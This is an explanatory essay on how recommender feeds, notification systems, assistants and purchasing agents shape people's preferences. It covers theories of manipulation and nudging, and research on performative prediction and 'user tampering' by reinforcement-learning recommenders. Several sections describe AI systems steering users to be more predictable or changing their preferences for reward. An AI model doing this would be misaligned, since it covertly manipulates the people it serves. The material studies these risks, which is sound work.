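# How AI systems shape preferences over time through context, timing and information filtering

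## What does it mean for an AI system to shape preferences?

A predictive system estimates how a person will respond to something and uses the estimate to decide what to show, say or do. Social media feeds, search engines, notification models, chat assistants and newer agents that buy things on a person's behalf all work this way. Such a system shapes preferences when the way it arranges a person's information, options and interactions causes a lasting change in what that person wants or believes. The change need not be bad. If a music app introduces a listener to jazz and she still loves it ten years later, the app has shaped a preference, and few people would object.

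Much of this influence involves no argument. The system places one item above another, sends a message in the evening rather than the morning, leaves a fact out of a summary, or gets someone to make a small decision before they have thought about it. Whether this counts as changing someone's preferences depends on what a preference is.

### Beliefs, choices and preferences

A belief is about what the world is like, a preference is a person's own ranking of one thing above another, and a choice is an action. Preferring one thing is different from claiming that it is simply better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) uses the term "mentalist" for the view that preferences are states of mind that combine with beliefs to produce choices. Choosing between two sweets may take little more than liking one of them. Choosing a university course depends heavily on beliefs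 about where the course leads, so new information can reverse the choice without changing the person's goals.

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice alone, without reference to the mind. In the simplest version, a person ranks X at least as high as Y if she picks X from some set of options that also contains Y. This is *revealed preference*, and most recommender systems (predictive systems that select and order items for each user) rely on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that shows the problem with reading it too literally. A guest stays at a friend's house for tea rather than going home. On the next visit the friend offers tea or cocaine, and the guest goes home. The guest's taste for tea may not have changed. What people choose depends on the options they are given, and a recommender system selects those options.

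People's mistakes also make it hard to infer what they want from what they do. In *If We Succeed* (2022), the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a machine that watches someone lose a game of chess. If it assumes the player is perfectly rational, it will conclude that the player wanted to lose. *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want*, a 2022 note from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, summarises an article in which Jonathan Stray, Luke Thorburn and Pri Bengani argue that we cannot tell what people want, or what is best for them, by watching their choices.

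A *stated preference*, by contrast, is what a person reports when asked. People are not always honest, though, and the wording of a question can change their answers. Stated and revealed preferences often disagree about news in particular. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied how people curate a feed around a persona and found that they traded off different values and considered the persona's social relationships, very little of which can be inferred from a click.

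A *reflectively endorsed preference* is what a person would want after careful deliberation, with the relevant facts, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. There is no easy way to find out what that is. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) also worry that this definition favors some states of mind over others. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge when they are emotional, so for them a calm mood is the wrong condition. Preferring to trust one's calm self or one's emotional self is a *meta-preference*, a preference about one's own preferences. So is wishing to be rid of a prejudice one notices in oneself. People also care how their preferences change, which Franklin and colleagues treat as a separate matter. A person might be glad to learn to like opera by going to the opera, but would resent acquiring the same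 taste through a technique she could not notice.

A preference can be defined as a disposition to rank or choose some options over others. It may show in what people do, what they say when asked, or what they conclude on reflection, and these can disagree. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) suggests one reason why, dividing preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. Someone can want to keep scrolling, aim to sleep by eleven and think of herself as a reader of books, all at once. Her clicks are probably better evidence of her wish to keep scrolling than of her bedtime goal or how she sees herself.

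### The loop

A predictive system goes round the same loop many times, often thousands of times for one person.

1. **It observes behaviour.** Schnabel and colleagues (2020) separate implicit signals, such as clicks, hovering and scrolling, from explicit ones, such as ratings. Implicit signals cost the user no effort but give her little control over what the system infers. According to Franklin and colleagues, industry has largely dropped ratings because they predict behaviour less well.
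2. **It predicts a response.** The model estimates how likely the person is to do various things with each candidate item.
3. **It selects an output.** This may be a ranking, a sentence, a message or a purchase.
4. **It records the reaction.** Ignoring an item counts as a reaction.
5. **It updates.** The reaction joins the person's history and affects the next prediction. Later retraining may also change the model for everybody.

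The social network X has published code that makes the middle steps concrete. For each post in its "For You" feed, X uses a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chat assistants, to predict the probabilities of different kinds of engagement. The model works from the user's history of likes, replies, shares and other interactions, as the trade outlet PPC Land reported in January 2026. The final score is a weighted combination, roughly of this form:

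score = w₁ · P(like) + w₂ · P(reply) + w₃ · P(share) + …

If engineers raise the weight that a ranking algorithm gives to replies, posts that start arguments will tend to rank higher, even if no user's taste has changed.

Other systems enter the loop with different material.

| System | Observes | Predicts | Selects | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | Likes, replies, pauses | Engagement with each post | Order of posts | The next like or scroll |
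| Search engine | Query, earlier clicks | Which results will be useful | Ranking, wording of a summary | Clicks, reworded queries |
| Notification model | App visits, time of day | Whether a message will bring the person back | Send or wait | A visit, or notifications switched off |
| Assistant with memory | Conversation, stored facts | Which answer will suit this person | Content, wording, emphasis | Follow-up questions, corrections, ratings |
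| Purchasing agent | Instructions, budget, past orders | Which product the person will accept | A shortlist or the order itself | Approval, complaint, return |

The notification model is the case where a company's objective is easiest to see. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System*, describe one that ByteDance runs on Douyin, a Chinese video app with more than a billion users. Each time the system wakes, it decides whether to send a notification now and how long to wait before it wakes again. Its target is a sum over the decision times remaining in a period such as a day:

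R_t = Σ_{j=t}^{T} (r_j⁺ − λ r_j⁻)

Here r⁺ is a reward when the user becomes active, r⁻ is a penalty for outcomes such as the user disabling notifications, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Operators can change λ without retraining the model. In a randomised online test, the system raised users' active days by 0.28% and cut the rate at which they disabled notifications by 1.9%. Both results measure behaviour, and someone who opens Douyin on an extra day may like it more than before or may only have seen a reminder.

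An assistant with memory can update within a single conversation, because a stored fact can affect its next answer. A purchasing agent that places orders itself changes the feedback loop differently. The person may never see the other options, and her failure to complain is then recorded as evidence of what she likes.

### Four mechanisms and one invented shopper

*Context* means the circumstances of a choice: the order of the options, the default, the framing, and any personal facts the system brings up. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition*, a 2026 paper on writing notifications with language models, suggests, for example, that a lunch offer framed around convenience on a rainy day may work better than a generic discount from the same restaurant.

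*Information filtering* means selecting, ranking, summarising or omitting information. It can mislead even when everything on the screen is true.

*Timing* matters because a message's effect depends on when someone receives it. The same paper points out that even a good dinner notification is wasted at six in the morning.

An *early commitment* is a small choice that a person makes before deliberating and that makes similar choices more likely later. In the psychological research that Kanwal and Tran review, people often come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their preferences were initially weak or uncertain.

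Ruth, a hypothetical person, meets all four. She has just moved to a new town and needs a news source and a phone. If asked, she says she wants a paper that covers the town council and a phone she can repair. The alternatives are a national politics site and a phone with a better camera.

A woman's AI assistant has stored a remark about blurred photographs of her son. When she asks it to compare phones, it uses this context and discusses cameras first, leaving repairs until the fourth paragraph. Her news feed filters what she sees. After she pauses over two stories about a national scandal, the feed fills with stories from a politics site and rarely shows the local paper, and she starts to think that little happens in her town. A search summary of "best phones" also filters her information by leaving out the repairable one.

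AI systems can shape a user's preferences through timing and early commitment. For example, one user gets notifications from a politics site at twenty to eleven, when she is usually in bed with her phone in her hand. She gets an offer on a camera phone the day she cracks her old screen. Her news app prompts her to pick a "main source" before she has read anything, and she picks the politics site. When a shopping assistant asks which phone she is leaning towards, she names the camera phone, and every later answer starts from that phone. A purchasing agent fills in the order.

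A month later, Ruth reads the politics site every night and owns the camera phone. No one has lied to her. It is still unclear whether her preferences have changed.

### Passing changes, lasting changes and side effects

Suppose that six months later, Ruth turns off the notifications and gets a feed that gives both news sources equal space. If she goes back to the local paper, the system changed her behaviour for a while without changing her preference much. If she still picks the politics site, and says that council meetings bore her, a lasting change looks more likely. Showing that the feed was responsible would still require comparing her with similar people who never used it, because people change for many reasons.

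The phone case needs a different test, which is to tell Ruth about the repairable phone that the summary left out. If she then wants to swap, she lacked information, but what she values in a phone hadn't changed. If she says she no longer cares about repairs, her values have changed. Both count as preference shaping when they last, but they need different remedies because only the first can be fixed by giving her the missing information.

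Kanwal and Tran build this separation into a formal model. They write x for the state of the world, θ for the person's preferences and b for her beliefs about the world. The system takes an action a, inside an interaction structure m, which covers how it presents information, frames options and elicits input. All of these affect the next moment:

(x_{t+1}, θ_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) ~ P( · | x_t, θ_t, b_t, a_t, m_t)

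A person's preferences and beliefs tomorrow depend, with some randomness, on those they hold today and on what the system and its designers did. Nobody can observe preferences or beliefs directly, so the system has to infer them from behaviour and language. This is difficult because a passing mood, a false belief and a new value can all produce the same click.

Perhaps Ruth would always have loved political news but had never tried it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes people learning what they already wanted from genuine value change, where even a well-informed person comes to want something different. The feed helped Ruth discover a taste if she was learning what she already wanted, but it may have helped create that taste if her values changed.

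Hunger, money worries and the nearness of a reward all shift what people choose, often only for as long as the condition lasts. But these temporary shifts can have lasting effects. Franklin and colleagues describe behaviour and preference as causing each other, so people also come to like what they do. Someone who starts reading in bed in response to notifications could therefore have a taste for it after a month.

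Preference shaping can be deliberate or unintended, however long its effects last. Schools and public health campaigns set out to change what people want, and many people approve of that. A platform can change preferences without planning to. *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) gives popularity bias as an example. A system recommends popular items more often, so more people choose them, and the new data make those items look even more popular. Repeated exposure also tends to make people like what they see. Users become less varied and more predictable, which suits the platform's owner even if no engineer intended it.

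This also means, as Ashton and Franklin point out, that one cannot tell whether a system is serving its users very well or has changed them to suit what it offers. That is a problem for the usual defence of recommender systems, which is that they estimate what people prefer and then provide it. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) question that defence and argue that such systems lack a coherent normative foundation.

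### Where the concern came from

One source was behavioural science, where Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008) popularised the idea of choice architecture, the way an environment presents options. They argued that small changes to it could alter behaviour without forbidding anything. Researchers then applied the idea to websites and recommender systems, where software can adjust the presentation for each visitor. The legal scholar Karen Yeung called the personalised, constantly updated version a hypernudge.

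The other source was Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), which took the argument into AI safety. An algorithm designed to maximise clicks can show people what they already like to click on. Russell argued that it can also change people to make their clicks easier to predict, because more predictable people will yield more clicks over time. He thought that people with extreme political views might be more predictable, so the algorithm would gain by moving users towards the extremes. It could learn to do this by trial and error, without anyone programming it to.

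This is a hypothesis about what such systems do, though Russell has sometimes written as if it were established. In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he states as fact that click-maximising algorithms will learn to manipulate people into being more predictable, and hedges only when he says the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation. In *If We Succeed* he more carefully calls the gradual moulding of preferences a possibility, and compares it to what culture and propaganda already do.

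Much of what worried him has a simpler explanation. Angry political posts get clicks today, so a system that optimizes only for the next click would show them to Ruth anyway. Changing her mind to get more clicks next year is slow, and the gain could easily be lost in the noise. Whether training would ever reward it depends on how far ahead the system counts the consequences of its actions, which formal models of incentives can make precise. Evidence for Russell's version would have to be more specific than a feed full of politics. It could be, for instance, a system that gives up clicks now to make the user more predictable later.

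## How does preference shaping differ from persuasion, nudging and manipulation?

Preference shaping is defined by its result, a lasting change in preferences, while persuasion, nudging and manipulation are ways of influencing people that may or may not have that result. One good argument may turn someone into a lifelong vegetarian, while a cafeteria that puts the fruit in front of the cake may change only a single lunch. So even if Ruth's feed has given her a lasting taste for national politics, we would still need to ask whether anyone persuaded, nudged or manipulated her.

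### Persuasion

An election leaflet is a clear example of persuasion. It has a named author and an obvious purpose, and a voter can check its claims or argue with them. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes rational persuasion as offering people reasons they can think about and evaluate. Coercion, which removes every reasonable option but one, is usually just as open, since someone who hands over her wallet at knifepoint knows she is being forced.

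People respond differently once they know that someone is trying to persuade them. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, argued that consumers learn what marketers want and which tactics they use, and draw on that knowledge to cope with persuasion attempts. Suppose a shop assistant tells Ruth that a phone really suits her. She takes this as a compliment until she remembers that he earns commission. The same words then sound like a sales tactic, and she can discount them, ask about repairs, or decide that he is right and buy the phone. An online summary, *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)*, lists this shift as the change-of-meaning principle. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, report that the original article has grown in importance since publication.

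But there has to be something to recognise. When Ruth's feed stops showing her the local paper, she has no compliment to reinterpret, and she can notice the change only if she knows what is missing. Her assistant's advice on phones falls in between. She can assess the advice about cameras, but she may not realise that the assistant put cameras first because of a remark she made months ago.

### Nudges and hypernudges

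Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as any feature of choice architecture that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding an option or significantly changing economic incentives. It must also be cheap and easy to avoid. Defaults are nudges because people tend to keep the option that is already selected. Framing can also be a nudge. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mentions evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if told it has a 90% survival rate than if told it has a 10% fatality rate. Some nudges, such as nutrition labels, give people reasons, so the line between nudging and persuasion is not sharp.

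Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, compared a speed hump with Google Maps. A driver is free to take the hump fast and put up with the jolt, or to ignore the suggested turn. But the hump slows everyone in the same way, including ambulances, while Google Maps tracks her car and the traffic and works out another route if she misses the turn. Yeung describes such a system as constantly readjusting in three directions. It changes a person's options in response to her own behaviour and surroundings, sends data back to the operator for storage and reuse, and adjusts what she sees based on trends across the whole population.

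Later writers used the word "hypernudge" for almost any digital nudge. Mills (2022), in *Finding the 'nudge' in hypernudge*, argued that personalisation alone does not set a hypernudge apart. One of Mills's examples is a programme that texted American high school students about their applications for student aid. It told them to begin the application, finish it or get their other documents ready, depending on how far they had got. The programme needed only a short script and an ordinary text-messaging system. Its messages were personal, but they changed only at set intervals and depended on one fact about each student. Google Maps, by contrast, changes its instructions immediately and draws on many streams of data.

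Mills therefore defines a hypernudge as a *system* of nudges that change over time in response to feedback. This creates a problem for the requirement that a nudge be easy to avoid. Ruth can easily ignore one notification. If the system then changes the hour and the headline, and sends a message about a friend, she can ignore each of these just as easily but still find it hard to avoid them all. Mills lists avoiding the nudges as one of the burdens that hypernudges may place on people, along with understanding the nudges and being experimented on.

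### What makes influence manipulative

Philosophers agree on many examples of manipulation but have not settled on a definition. Susser and colleagues define it as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting their weaknesses as a decision-maker. The influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by asking themselves why they chose as they did. This would explain why people feel played when they discover they were manipulated. The definition also distinguishes nudges that openly help people think, such as nutrition labels, from those that work through biases people do not notice. Putting healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulative for this reason, though the benefit may still justify it.

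Susser and colleagues think digital systems are well suited to this kind of influence because personal data can expose a particular person's weakness at a particular moment. They cite a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents, which described detecting when teenagers felt insecure. Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation does not have to be hidden. In one of his examples, Zaire works in online marketing and does not plan to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she starts seeing advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly how the targeting works and that the advertisers want her money. She tries to ignore the ads but begins to doubt her decision anyway. Guilt trips are often just as obvious to their targets. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, in *Strengthening the EU AI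 Act* (2023), accept covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation but, for this reason, warn against relying on it in every case.

Klenk also argues that the hidden-influence view wrongly makes manipulation depend on whether the target notices it. On that view, a salesman who appeals to a car buyer's pride is not manipulating him if the buyer sees through the appeal, although the salesman has done exactly the same thing. The view would also encourage governments to educate the public when they should be restraining the manipulators. Susser and colleagues partly answer this objection by writing that *attempted* covertness is central, which means the salesman tried to manipulate the buyer and failed. That seems right about the salesman, but it does not help with the Zaire case, because the advertisers' motive was never a secret.

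Other accounts define manipulation by its effect on a person's reasoning, but the threshold is hard to set. A definition that requires bypassing reason entirely, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, excludes nagging and guilt trips, while one that counts any non-rational influence includes dressing up for a job interview. Sunstein (2025), in *Defining Manipulation*, proposes that manipulation fails to respect the victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* he asked whether a statement or action "sufficiently" engages that capacity, a test that depends heavily on how "sufficiently" is interpreted.

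Noggle's own theory, the Mistake Account (2025), is that manipulation works by getting someone to make a mistake. The mistake may be a false belief, an emotion that does not fit the situation, or too much attention to something that matters little. It may also be *akrasia*, acting against one's own better judgement, which is how Noggle explains manipulation by pressure. Whether pressure always works that way is still open. A parent who buys a phone for a nagging teenager may have sensibly judged that a quiet evening is worth the money, and so may not be acting against their better judgement.

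Klenk's alternative concerns the attitude of the person exerting the influence. M acts manipulatively towards S if and only if:

- M aims for S to do, think or feel something, b, by means of some method m; and
- M disregards whether m reveals to S whatever reasons she may have for b.

A car dealer may sincerely believe that a car is right for a customer and still meet both conditions for manipulation. It depends on whether he would have made the same pitch even if it did nothing to show her *why* the car was right. Klenk first called this attitude carelessness. In *Rethinking Manipulation* he changed the term to indifference, because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan thoroughly.

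This broad definition includes parents who distract a toddler and well-meaning designers who pick a default because it works. Klenk accepts this, and suspects that manipulation is often permissible. As a result, calling something manipulative is no longer much of an accusation. By this definition, a company that tests two versions of a button and keeps the one that gets more clicks is manipulating its customers, but that doesn't establish whether it has wronged them.

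### Four dimensions for AI systems

A definition of manipulation may not be necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes Anne Barnhill's advice, for many practical purposes, to find the feature of an influence that led someone to call it manipulative and ask whether that feature is a problem. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) takes a similar approach to software, separating incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

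A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. It may never act on that incentive, for example because it has too little data. It has *intent* if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Intent in this sense describes how the system works. It does not imply that the system is conscious or excuse its designers from responsibility. Henry Ashton has proposed a test for intent with four conditions: the system had alternatives, it could observe the result, it foresaw that its action would cause the result, and the result benefited it. These conditions are hard to check in a neural network because its predictions are rarely stored in a form people can read.

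*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Asking her whether she is aware is unreliable, because she may misunderstand the system, and the question may prompt her to say yes. Judging *harm* requires comparing the outcome with what would have happened otherwise. For a recommender, the alternative could be a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's or none at all, and each choice can give a different answer.

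Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They argue that someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. By that reasoning, the baby advertisements coerced Zaire. That can't be right, since nobody took away any of her options, and the paper itself cites a definition of coercion as limiting a person's acceptable choices to one. It is better to allow that some manipulation happens in plain sight, and to treat covertness as something that often makes influence worse.

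### Three cases

Ruth might use three systems. The first is a chatbot, clearly labelled as a campaign group's own, that argues for a yes vote in a local referendum. The second is her feed, which drifts over several months from town news to national scandals because each update follows recent clicks. Nobody at the company wanted or noticed the change. The third is her phone, which buzzes at nine each evening to remind her to read the local paper because she set it to.

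| Account | Labelled chatbot | Drifting feed | Requested reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary persuasion | Yes | No, the ranking makes no argument | No, she has already decided |
| Nudge or hypernudge | Mainly neither, since it argues | Hypernudge in Mills's sense | Nudge |
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | No, unless it conceals its tactics | Hidden but unintended | No |
| Disrespect for deliberation (Sunstein) | Depends on what it says | Plausibly yes | No |
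| Induced mistake (Noggle) | If it misleads her or wears her down | If she ends up misinformed or scrolls against her own judgement | No |
| Indifference to revealing reasons (Klenk) | Yes, if its makers use whatever works | Yes, if someone or something aims at her engagement | No |
| Carroll and colleagues' dimensions | Likely incentive and intent, low covertness, harm depends | Possible incentive, doubtful intent, high covertness, disputed harm | Low on all four |

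The chatbot's label tells Ruth who is speaking and what they want, and she can answer back, but it doesn't tell her what methods the chatbot uses. Suppose the developers trained it on thousands of conversations to produce the largest possible shift towards yes, and it talks to her about bus fares because her data suggest that she is short of money. Even if every sentence is true, Klenk's definition would count this as manipulative, since the developers would have kept whatever worked. Under Susser and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on whether hidden targeting is enough when the aim is public. It probably is if the chatbot exploits her money worries, and probably not if bus fares are the part of the referendum that affects her most.

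The accounts disagree most about the feed. A ranking model that scores each post by the chance of a click does not predict Ruth's tastes six months from now, so it fails Ashton's foresight condition, and on the strict hidden-influence view it does not manipulate her. It may count as manipulation under Sunstein's wording, which does not mention intent, because Ruth cannot deliberate about what the feed leaves out. She also now believes that little happens in her town. If that is false, the feed has led her into a mistake of the kind Noggle describes.

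The intention could also come from outside the model. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several places to look: the designers' aims, the product's purpose, the user's own intention, and the foreseeable effects. Foreseeability works like negligence in law. A company that never wanted Ruth to lose interest in the council may still be responsible if it knew that feeds tend to drift. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, a blog post by Klenk, similarly asks whether an influence is non-accidental. That seems the more useful question for a feed designed to follow clicks, even if nobody chose where the clicks would lead. The harm may also be too small to notice on any one evening. *Manipulation and the AI Act* points out that years of mindless scrolling matter even though one lost chance to do the laundry hardly does.

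Even if the feed manipulated Ruth, she may still be autonomous. Klenk and Hancock argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation* (2019) that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, and that a loss of autonomy has to be shown by empirical testing.

The reminder changes what Ruth does, and after a year it may change what she likes, but nobody should object to it. It does show a weakness in Sunstein's earlier wording, because Ruth reflected when she set the reminder, and the buzz at nine o'clock does not engage her capacity for reflection. Klenk makes a related objection to Sunstein, that people often have good reasons for acting without deliberating. Carroll and colleagues also accept that a user can meaningfully consent to influence, for example by asking a recommender to get her to learn more mathematics.

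If the phone detects that she is more likely to tap at 10:40, moves the reminder to that time and adds a link to the politics site, it goes beyond what she agreed to.

### Is any of this new?

Every environment shapes people's preferences. Parents, schools, fashions and newspapers all do this, and so do shops, which have to put some product at eye level. Thaler and Sunstein defend nudging on these grounds, arguing that designers cannot avoid influencing people and so may as well do it for people's benefit. Carroll and colleagues accept much of this argument. Almost any AI system that interacts with people will influence them, and a tutoring system that did not change what students believe would be useless. If all influence counted as manipulation, the definition would cover tutoring systems as well as content feeds.

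Noggle's entry argues that the fact that some influence is unavoidable doesn't make every deliberate use of it acceptable. In its example, Jones is travelling to a job interview on a crowded subway car and can't help bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. I think this argument works against a designer who knowingly exploits a bias. It is weaker against a feed that drifts without anyone intending it to, where the case for concern has to rest on what is different about the system.

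*Individual prediction* is a difference of degree. A good shopkeeper knows her regulars, and Mills's text messages show that some personalisation needs very little technology. A large platform can estimate how each user will respond to each of many posts, even if no employee has met them.

*Continuous adjustment* is also a matter of degree. A salesman watches his customer's face and changes his pitch within seconds, whereas a newspaper editor waits for sales figures. Software can adjust as fast as the salesman and keep adjusting for years.

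Yeung's point about *scale* is how much one operator can do with one decision. A speed hump affects a car or two at a time, while a single change at Facebook can reach millions of users. In one experiment on whether emotions spread between users, Facebook altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 people without telling them. Scale alone is not new, since broadcasters have reached millions of people for decades.

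*Private delivery* also has precedents, in every confidential chat, but its effect on accountability changes. Rivals, journalists and regulators can all see a billboard, but they may not see a message delivered privately. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who argues that the usual test in consumer law, how a reasonable person would understand an advertisement, fits badly when a company targets one individual at a particular moment in her day. The company may produce so many versions that it cannot monitor them all or recover them afterwards.

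All four are differences of degree, but older forms of influence seldom combined them. A salesman could adapt to Ruth but had to serve one customer at a time, and a television advertisement reached everyone with the same words. A feed or a chatbot can adapt to each of millions of people where no one else can see it, and that combination is the closest of these differences to a difference in kind.

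Calling an influence "preference shaping" doesn't show that it is strong. In 1958 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared a consumer targeted by advertising to a man whom demons fill with sudden passions for silk shirts and orange squash. Four decades later Michael Phillips used a large body of evidence to argue that advertising's critics had vastly overestimated its power over consumers. Critics of feeds and chatbots may be overestimating their power too, and we can only find out through experiments.

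## Why would a system built to predict people end up changing them?

Suppose a company scores Ruth's news feed by how accurately it predicts her clicks. The score can rise because the model gets better at predicting her, for example by learning that she reads about planning disputes on Sundays. This is presumably what the company intended. But the score can also rise because Ruth becomes easier to predict. If she ends up reading nothing but national scandals, even a crude model will guess her clicks correctly.

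In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call the second route *auto-induced distributional shift*, meaning a change in the data a learning system receives that is caused by the system's own outputs. If a crash-prediction model trained in summer is used on snowy roads, its data have shifted, but the model didn't cause the shift. A collision alarm does cause one, because drivers who hear it brake and the predicted crash never happens. Preventing crashes is the alarm's purpose, so a shift of this kind isn't bad in itself.

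A feed can alter the data it collects by changing who uses it or what its users like. A site full of inflammatory stories may lose its moderate readers, and those who stay will be more alike and easier to predict, even if nobody has changed their mind. More accurate predictions therefore don't show that anyone's preferences have changed.

### Whether training finds the second route

Krueger and colleagues separate three easily confused ideas about incentives. An incentive is *present* if some behaviour would raise the system's score. It is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

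The system has an incentive to narrow Ruth's tastes if readers with narrower tastes are easier to predict. But if training only compares tonight's prediction with tonight's click, it never rewards a change that makes her easier to predict in March, and the incentive stays hidden. A system that does take March's predictions into account might still not act on the incentive, perhaps because it has too little data to learn what changes people.

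Incentives are hard to study in a large system because good behaviour might only mean that the learner hasn't yet found how to exploit them. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two very simple environments, which they call unit tests, where a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it.

In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. If it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, it does worse on that number now, but the other number is no longer random in the next round. A learner fails the test if it accepts the worse guess to make its future task easier.

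The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next round's reward by one point. The researchers set the learner to count only its current reward, so it should defect every time. Cooperating is a failure here because it resembles a feed giving up a click today to make its reader more profitable tomorrow.

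Learners trained in the ordinary way almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added *population-based training*, an outer loop that runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and randomly varies the copies' training settings. With large populations, the learners often failed. A learner that happens to cooperate tends to end an interval in a better position, so the outer loop copies it, even though each learner still optimizes only its current reward.

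The failures continued when the interval was a single round. The researchers' explanation is that a learner that cooperates now has probably just cooperated, and so is probably collecting the higher rewards in the bottom row. The same correlation can mislead a learner with no outer loop. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, settled on cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, even though it was set to ignore the future. It was mostly comparing the −½ it got from repeated defection with the 0 it got from repeated cooperation.

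The researchers also built a toy news recommender with several types of user, where seeing a topic at the top of the feed always increased a user's interest in it. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate and improved it sooner. It also made users' interests drift faster and further, and the user base usually collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Rotating learners between environments, which had fixed the unit tests, didn't work well here. Because the researchers wrote the drift into the environment, the experiment isn't evidence of whether news changes real readers this way. It does show that changing the training method can increase the drift when the goal stays the same.

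Ordinary product testing plausibly works as an outer loop too, even if few companies train their feeds with this exact method. If a company gives two versions of a feed to different users for two months and keeps the one with more clicks in the final week, it will favour a version that changed its users during the earlier weeks in ways that made them click more.

### Predictions that alter their own data

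Textbook machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source that the model cannot affect. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, dropped that assumption with one change to the usual formula:

PR(θ) = E_{Z ~ D(θ)} [ ℓ(Z; θ) ]

θ stands for the numbers that define the model, Z for a data point such as a reader and whether she clicked, and ℓ for the size of the model's error on that point. D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears once the company has deployed model θ. The formula gives the average error of a model on the people it has itself affected, which the paper calls performative risk.

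Because θ appears twice, there are two ways to lower the result. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls them *learning*, which means fitting people as they are now, and *steering*, which means changing them so that errors are smaller.

The biased-coin example in the original paper shows the difference, and it also works with clicks. Suppose 70% of a group of readers would click on a political story if the feed had no effect on them. The feed shows the story more prominently when the model predicts a higher click rate, and every ten percentage points of prediction above 50% add two points to the true click rate. The model starts by predicting 70%, and 74% click. Engineers retrain it to predict 74%, and nearly 75% click. After a few more rounds, the model predicts 75% and 75% click.

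But the model with the lowest error in this example predicts 83%, although only 77% of readers then click. It exaggerates what readers want, and its prediction leads more of them to click. The prediction is still more than six points too high, but readers now behave more alike, which makes them easier to predict. The average squared error falls from 0.188 to 0.183.

Ordinary retraining will not find that model. If engineers deployed it, they would see that 77% of readers had clicked, correct the prediction downwards, and end up back at 75%. Perdomo and colleagues call the 75% model *performatively stable*, because it is the best model for the data it produces. They proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if the error function is well behaved and people don't react too strongly to changes in the model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends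 this result to any online learning method whose average shortfall against the best fixed model shrinks to zero, with no condition on how people respond. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, still treats the stable model and the best-scoring model as the two natural targets.

In this theory, plain retraining doesn't search for ways to steer people, but it can still change them without the company noticing. At the stable point, the predictions are exactly right, and nothing in the data shows that the figure was once 70%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber. In *Performative Learning Theory* (2026), Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove that there is a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. In the worst case they consider, an app's existing users fulfil its predictions while the wider population does the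 opposite.

### User tampering

Reinforcement learning is different because it can directly reward a system for steering users. The system learns by trial and error which sequence of actions brings the most total reward, so it can learn to take actions that reduce reward now but increase it later. *User tampering* is when a recommender trained this way changes a user's preferences in order to get more reward.

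*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) distinguishes tampering that a system could learn from tampering that it does. Tampering is *learnable* if the system's recommendations can affect what the user likes and some such effect would raise its reward. A system *exploits* tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended had it trained in a world where recommendations never changed anyone's preferences. Checking for exploitation therefore means comparing two training runs, which is easy in a simulation but nearly impossible on a real platform.

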